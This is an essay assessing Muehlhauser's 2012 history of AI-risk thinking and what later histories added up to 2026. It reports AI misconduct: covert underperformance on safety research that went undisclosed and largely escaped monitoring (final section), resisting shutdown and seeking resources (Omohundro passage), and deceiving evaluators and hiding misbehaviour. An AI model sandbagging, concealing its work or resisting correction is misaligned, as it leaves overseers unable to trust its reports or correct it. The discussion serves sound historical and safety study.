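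The aim did not change when the institute opened. In September 2000 Yudkowsky marked much of the plan obsolete, mainly because he now thought a private team could build the seed AI with fewer resources. His announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) described the text he hoped to take to the May gathering as being about "How to build a self-improving or 'seed' AI." In a mailing-list reply the following January, Yudkowsky (2001) said he had worked out how to build it himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. The woman he was answering asked where she could find the plans, the funding and the staff.

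Safety became part of the institute's purpose in stages. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, gives the purpose stated in the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" appears in the first filing, for 2000, but the institute probably wrote that filing in 2001. In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute was analysing Friendly AI and starting to promote it to other projects. The institute's long-term purpose was still to build the first transhuman AI itself, and in July it launched a programming language, Flare, to help build it.

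The larger change was in how necessary Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI was. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls that in 2001 he saw it as something to do "just to be sure". He did not yet know whether a superintelligence could turn everything in its reach into paperclips. He changed his mind while writing a science fiction story about a device that forces the future into a particular outcome without thinking. He came to see intelligence as the same general sort of process, one that would steer the world towards whatever goal its makers had put in. He then saw that his own 1997 AI design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, leaving a universe full of computers with no programs to run. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates this realization to late 2002. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

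These dates are approximate. Yudkowsky is not sure in what order things happened, and one reader who was there thought most of the change came about a year earlier. Still, nothing in this record fits an AI safety organization in May 2000. The best defence of Muehlhauser's phrase is that the 2000 version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" already included some discussion of "friendly" superintelligence, as the survey mentions. But the institute's filings did not describe its aim as theory until 2010, when the purpose became to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) left out this change before Muehlhauser did, describing the institute as a leader in studying AI's impact since 2000.

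Yudkowsky had described his mistake at length in public, and the survey mentions *The Plan to Singularity* by name, so Muehlhauser was not hiding anything. But the survey leaves out Yudkowsky's change of mind, which is probably the most useful episode in the modern history. Yudkowsky was clever and well-meaning, had read Vinge, and thought about little else for years, yet he spent those years trying to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He did so because he feared another technology more, much as Moravec had feared viruses and asteroids. He did not stop even when he noticed the problem, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he attributes this mostly to his reluctance to give up being able to say he was ready to start coding. Anyone hoping to persuade AI developers in 2012 needed to know this, because it suggests that intelligent developers who care about the outcome may not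 recognize the danger unaided, and that even those who do may keep building.

### "Creating Friendly AI"

Muehlhauser calls Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) "both frustrating and brilliant". He found it disorganized and opaque. He also complained that it used private terms where standard ones existed, such as "supergoals" for final goals, and cited hardly any of the relevant earlier work. The table of contents supports the complaint about vocabulary, as it shows a glossary of about 46 pages, starting on page 230. Yudkowsky disagreed about the citations, writing as late as 2006 that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite".

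The praise is for taking on problems that machine ethics had mostly left alone. Muehlhauser lists nine without explaining them. One is wireheading, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal and stops pursuing its task. Another is "subgoal stomp", in which something the machine pursued only as a means displaces the end it was supposed to serve. "External reference semantics" is a proposed design in which the machine treats its present goals as a fallible guess at what its programmers meant, which gives it a reason to accept correction. This partly answers Wiener, who had asked for the right purpose before anyone switched the machine on. Minsky's objection still applies, because the programmers may not have meant anything definite.

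Muehlhauser presents the publication as a significant event, and his evidence is high praise from Goertzel and Drexler. Both quotations also appear at the front of the work. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, which had hosted the gathering where Yudkowsky and the others discussed founding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky was also one of Foresight's senior associates. Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007. Their praise may well have been sincere, but it doesn't show that the work had reached anyone outside a small circle.

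Yudkowsky later disowned the work, and his website describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". The survey doesn't mention this. The disavowal needn't undermine Muehlhauser's judgement, because he praises the choice of problems more than the solutions, but the work would mislead a reader looking for Yudkowsky's current views.

### The institute's record

Muehlhauser says the institute was for many years "little more than a vehicle for Yudkowsky's research". Its tax filings for 2002 to 2004 show grants to Yudkowsky. Thiel gave $100,000 in February 2006, and Muehlhauser dates the institute "as we know it today" from that gift. It then put much of its effort into building a movement through its annual Singularity Summit and the blog posts that became LessWrong. Yudkowsky and three collaborators did technical work between 2005 and 2007 but published almost none of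 it, partly because they did not want to speed up AI.

Muehlhauser writes that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than it had published in 2001 to 2011 combined. He lists eight against five, but this includes papers by research associates, who were not on the staff. He says that staff papers alone might only tie with the earlier total of four. The 2012 papers had also not yet appeared. On either count, the institute had published about one peer-reviewed paper every two or three years from 2001 to 2011.

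He also calls FHI the world's only other major institute largely focused on existential risk. That seems fair given the word "major", since the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Seth Baum and Tony Barrett had founded in 2011, was new and very small. "Largely focused" is more doubtful, because Bostrom also worked on human enhancement and the Singularity Summit covered subjects as remote as regenerative medicine.

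Karnofsky published his assessment for GiveWell, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on 11 May 2012, seven weeks after the survey. In it he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He wrote that the argument for Friendly AI had always seemed to him to skip important steps. He thought the institute had ignored the difference between an agent, which acts on its conclusions, and a tool, which only displays them. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it works out the best route but doesn't drive the car. If people could build very powerful AI as a tool, they might not need a perfect set of goals for it. He also thought that an AI maximizing a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, since its designers might have made a mistake. He saw few impressive endorsements or achievements at the institute, and little connection between its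 activities and its enormous goal.

Muehlhauser replied that some of Karnofsky's objections were correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, and that the others were wrong, but the institute had never answered them clearly in writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group. His reply was generous and franker than the survey, where he had listed the improvements of 2011, including the institute's first strategic plan and donor database, without calling the earlier situation a failure. He had also written there that the institute had adopted best practices for accounting, but he had not mentioned that, according to Timelines, two former employees stole $118,803 in 2009. That is more than the Thiel gift that he treats as the institute's second birth.

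The two accounts agree on most of the facts they both cover. Karnofsky was asking whether a donor should give the institute money, and the survey leaves out much of what a donor would need to know.

### The closing tally

By 2012, concern about AI risk had also reached a wider public. In 1997 the cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick predicted that machines would overtake humans within a couple of decades and threaten their existence. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up developing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Many readers dismissed him as a Luddite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil included a chapter on existential risks in his 2005 bestseller but said little about AI. He trusted the free market to give machines human values, and expected AI to share them "because it will be us". Muehlhauser calls this treatment cursory.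 In his account, AI risk became a "mainstream" topic in analytic philosophy only with a 2010 paper by David Chalmers and an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted to the subject.

Muehlhauser ends the survey by asking what people had done in the two decades since the Extropians list began. He adds that nobody recorded earlier discussions at MIT's AI lab, because the web was not yet popular. But in 1979 McCorduck had published her conversation with Fredkin.

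Muehlhauser's list begins with talking, and he thinks people had spent hundreds of thousands of hours on it. Over twenty years, 400,000 hours is equivalent to about ten people working full time. Under organization, he counts the mailing lists along with the institutes. Under resources, he says that many wealthy people and thousands of others were willing to pay, but he gives no total. He says outreach had persuaded some researchers working on general AI to take safety "quite seriously", though he names none of them. It had also reached many of the people around Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities.

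Most of these entries describe effort rather than what it achieved, which a strategist would want to know. The entry on research comes closest to covering results. Muehlhauser writes that most research so far had gone into becoming less confused about what the problem was, how worried to be and what to do. There was also some technical work on decision theory and the mathematics of AI goals, as well as Yudkowsky's unpublished research. Muehlhauser ends the entry by writing that most of the known problems "aren't even well-defined at this point" in 2012, although Good had hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

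## What later lists and histories added, 2012 to 2026

A few weeks after the survey, Muehlhauser posted *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a list of 82 works that readers could use to check the survey, and asked what he had missed. The list generally includes only works that analyse at length either how likely AI risk is or what might solve it, and it leaves out most work on machine ethics. The finished version, a MIRI document dated May 2013, has 89 works.

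Of the works in the draft, 59 date from 1991 to 2011, and the survey names 23 of them (39 percent). A work counts as named if the survey gives its title or its author and year, and a chapter counts if the survey names its author's book. This rule is generous. It includes two works that appear only among those Yudkowsky could have cited, and two papers by Hanson that appear only as dates in a bracket.

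The survey covers Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom, the subjects of its three portraits, far better than it covers anyone else. It names nine of their ten works among the 59, but only 14 of the 49 by other people. It omits all five by John Storrs Hall, who wrote about the ethics of self-improving machines, and all six that Goertzel wrote or co-wrote, though it does cite his 2012 paper on Nanny AI. A short history can do without many of the missing works, but a few of them matter. The draft also has gaps, including Wiener, whom the survey omits too.

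### Why a harmless goal could be dangerous

The most serious omission after 1990 is "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that machines with very different goals would end up pursuing the same subgoals. His example is a machine whose only goal is to win at chess. That goal alone, without malice or a fear of death, gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't win if they did. More computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to acquire them, and perhaps to break into other people's. It has a reason to make itself smarter, even if its designers never intended this, and to stop them from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would win fewer games.

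Part of the argument comes from economics. A machine that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, so a trader could take everything it has by repeating the cycle. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that a machine that understood this would rewrite itself to behave more like the rational agent of economic theory.

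Wiener and Minsky had worried about machines with the wrong purpose. Omohundro argued that almost any purpose is enough to make a machine dangerous, and the survey includes no argument like his. A newcomer could read the whole survey without learning why Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected a powerful AI to be dangerous by default.

Omohundro gives a good reason to fear a machine that pursues one goal single-mindedly, but a weaker reason to think that people will build one. Burden and colleagues report a comparison with aeroplanes made by Ben Garfinkel, a later critic. Most combinations of open and closed windows leave at least one open, but aeroplanes fly with their windows closed because engineers don't choose at random. Developers might likewise choose designs that don't grab resources, especially if weaker machines misbehave first and give them time to learn. Burden and colleagues reply that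 machines might become good at deception quite suddenly, in which case the useful warnings would stop.

Muehlhauser almost certainly knew of Omohundro, who had presented a paper on self-improving AI at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2007. In 2010 the institute published a paper by Carl Shulman on what Omohundro's "drives" meant for catastrophic risks. The draft bibliography lists these papers.

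### Arms races, a textbook and a judge

Shulman wrote or co-wrote five of the 59 works. The survey includes the title of one but not his name. In 2009 he and Armstrong wrote "Arms races and intelligence explosions", an extended abstract for the institute. Muehlhauser asked in his introduction how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, so the abstract was one of the most relevant works his own employer had published.

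The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would fight a catastrophic war over whether to build godlike machines. The prediction was extravagant, but the danger it described came from human politics, a subject the survey mostly ignores.

The survey also omits the third edition, dated 2010, of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The book was the standard introduction to the field, and this edition discussed the risk from very intelligent machines and cited both Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Muehlhauser knew this, since *Timeline of AI safety* lists a LessWrong post he wrote in March 2011, "AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook". The survey cites only the 1995 edition, as one more work that Yudkowsky should have mentioned. The 2010 edition would have been better evidence than anything Muehlhauser offers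 for his claim that some AI researchers had come to take safety seriously.

The survey mentions *Catastrophe* (2004), by the judge Richard Posner, only in a list of books by people who shared Joy's fears. Posner worried that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". In 2013 Muehlhauser looked at Posner again on MIRI's blog and found that his analysis seemed to be independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as the *Timeline of AI safety* records. Posner was a good example of the independent discovery that Muehlhauser had hoped to measure in the survey.

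### Sorting the field by proposal

By November 2012 Muehlhauser was helping to write a very different survey. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser (2012), in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, set out to cover every major proposal for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide variety of tasks. They said they had met nobody who knew all the proposals and had not known them all themselves. Muehlhauser is not an author of the journal version, but in it Kaj Sotala, a MIRI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thank him for extensive help.

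Muehlhauser had sorted the modern history by person. Sotala and Yampolskiy sort it by what someone would have to do.

| Type of proposal | Examples | Main weakness, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Societal measures | Review boards, mass surveillance, a ban on AGI | Treaties are hard to verify, and the economic and military rewards could start an arms race |
| External constraints | Confining the machine, asking it only safe questions, resetting it | People can't rely on them against a superhuman machine, and some teams won't use them |
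| Internal design | Having the machine learn human values, copying how the human brain works | Human values may be impossible to formalise, and a copy of the brain may not be exact enough |

Sotala and Yampolskiy arrange the proposals so that a reader can compare them. Muehlhauser's survey presents Oracle AI as a topic people discussed on mailing lists. Sotala and Yampolskiy judge that it could help a cautious team but would do nothing to stop a careless one, and that an arms race would tempt its owners to remove the limits. They also discuss Shulman's suggestion of giving a machine goals that are easy to satisfy. Such a machine might get nearly its maximum reward just for behaving well, and people could cut off the reward if they suspected anything, so it would gain little by attacking them. But Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that it would also have a reason to hide anything that looked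 like misbehaviour.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also report the views of sceptics, whom Muehlhauser's survey leaves out. Dmytry had complained of the same omission in Muehlhauser's timeline. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from more immediate threats. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that there are no good examples of algorithms that anyone could keep improving indefinitely. The physicist David Deutsch argued that superintelligence is impossible, because human minds can already reason about anything and computers can only speed up the work.

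Sotala and Yampolskiy answer those who think AGI is too remote to matter by comparing it with asteroids. Even on a pessimistic estimate, the chance that an asteroid will threaten civilization in the next hundred years is below 0.1 percent, yet most people think the subject is worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider AGI considerably more likely than that. This is a fair reply to anyone who says unlikely dangers deserve no attention, but it doesn't address McDermott's or Deutsch's arguments.

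This arrangement leaves out the history, so a reader can't tell who had read whom or whether two people reached the same proposal separately.

### What an academic history changed

In their chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues describe the history as the growth of an academic field. They divide it into an age of speculation before 2000, a period of more formal argument that ended with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and a modern period of experiments on working systems. They focus on Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the middle period, which supports two of Muehlhauser's three choices.

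The third choice looks better because later researchers came to take Hanson's case for gradual progress much more seriously. Paul Christiano, one of the best known, argued that a slightly worse version of a new technology usually comes first, especially when many people are trying to build it. AI Impacts studied past technologies and found that sudden jumps were rare.

Burden and colleagues don't think this removes the danger. In a scenario described by Christiano, many AI systems slowly take over tasks such as policing and running companies. Their makers have trained them to reduce reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime, or to increase wealth on paper. As the systems get better at this, people gradually lose most of their control. The survey treats AI risk almost entirely as a matter of intelligence explosions, so it would not have prepared readers for a gradual loss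 of control.

The survey also omits artificial neural networks, which began to transform AI later in 2012. Developers now train a network by trial and error, with feedback on its results, and Burden and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The feedback may reward something other than what people want, so that the system learns to fool its judges, much like Wiener's bottle factory. Or the feedback may be right, but the system acquires some other goal and behaves well only until its makers release it.

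Some problems also became better defined. Nate Soares and others studied a machine with a shutdown button. The machine will resist being shut down if it values shutdown too little, and will try to make people press the button if it values shutdown too much. Its designers could instead make it indifferent, but Burden and colleagues say it would then take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result was not among the best. The problem remains hard, but Muehlhauser's complaint about ill-defined problems no longer applies to it.

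### Who used Muehlhauser's work

Later writers have made more visible use of the companion timeline than of the survey itself. *Timeline of AI safety*, by Issa Rice and others, cites the companion timeline seven times, always for works published before 1980. Rice's timeline repeats the mistaken credit to Lukasiewicz for an idea of Good's, and calls the author of *Other Worlds Than Ours* "Cecil Maxwell", omitting the surname Cade. But it also has entries for Wiener and Omohundro, which fill two of Muehlhauser's largest gaps.

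Open Philanthropy hosts a copy of the companion timeline, saved on 31 May 2016 and credited to lukeprog, Muehlhauser's LessWrong username. Muehlhauser had joined Open Philanthropy's staff by then and wrote its 2016 study of past AI forecasts, so the copy mainly shows that he still found his own work useful and is weak evidence of recognition by a large funder.

### A hostile history of the same people

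The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote about much the same network in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their hopes of utopia are driving the race to build AGI. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and that engineers should build systems with defined tasks instead.

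The survey supports Gebru and Torres on who belonged to the network. Muehlhauser openly describes the Extropians list and the World Transhumanist Association, though he treats them as ordinary background, while Gebru and Torres consider these ties an indictment. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field as separating from transhumanism after 2012, which they would dispute. But a movement's origins can't show whether a machine would resist being switched off, and Turing and Wiener had voiced their fears decades before the Extropians list existed. The point about testing is stronger because it doesn't depend on the movement's origins.

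In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already objected that an earlier version of the argument lumps together people who disagree with one another and ignores transhumanists on the political left. Hughes had run the World Transhumanist Association, so he was defending his own side. But the objection is reasonable, since even Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about most of what mattered for policy.

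### The field in 2026

The survey's account of outreach now looks incomplete, because people who spread the worry about AI also helped start two of the companies now building it. Muehlhauser could have known only part of this in 2012. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Thiel was an early investor. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey reports that Thiel later warned Altman how many of OpenAI's staff Yudkowsky had won over.

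Muehlhauser counted two major institutes in 2012, FHI and MIRI. Stephen McAleese estimated in "AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025" that about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, after the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020. Yudkowsky founded MIRI to build a superintelligence, but it now campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. He and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

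Research has changed even more, because researchers now have capable machines to test. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was described as making AI more capable, and about 10 percent when it was described as safety research. It didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap.

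This is not a clear case of Omohundro's drives, because the drop went together with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The work included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.
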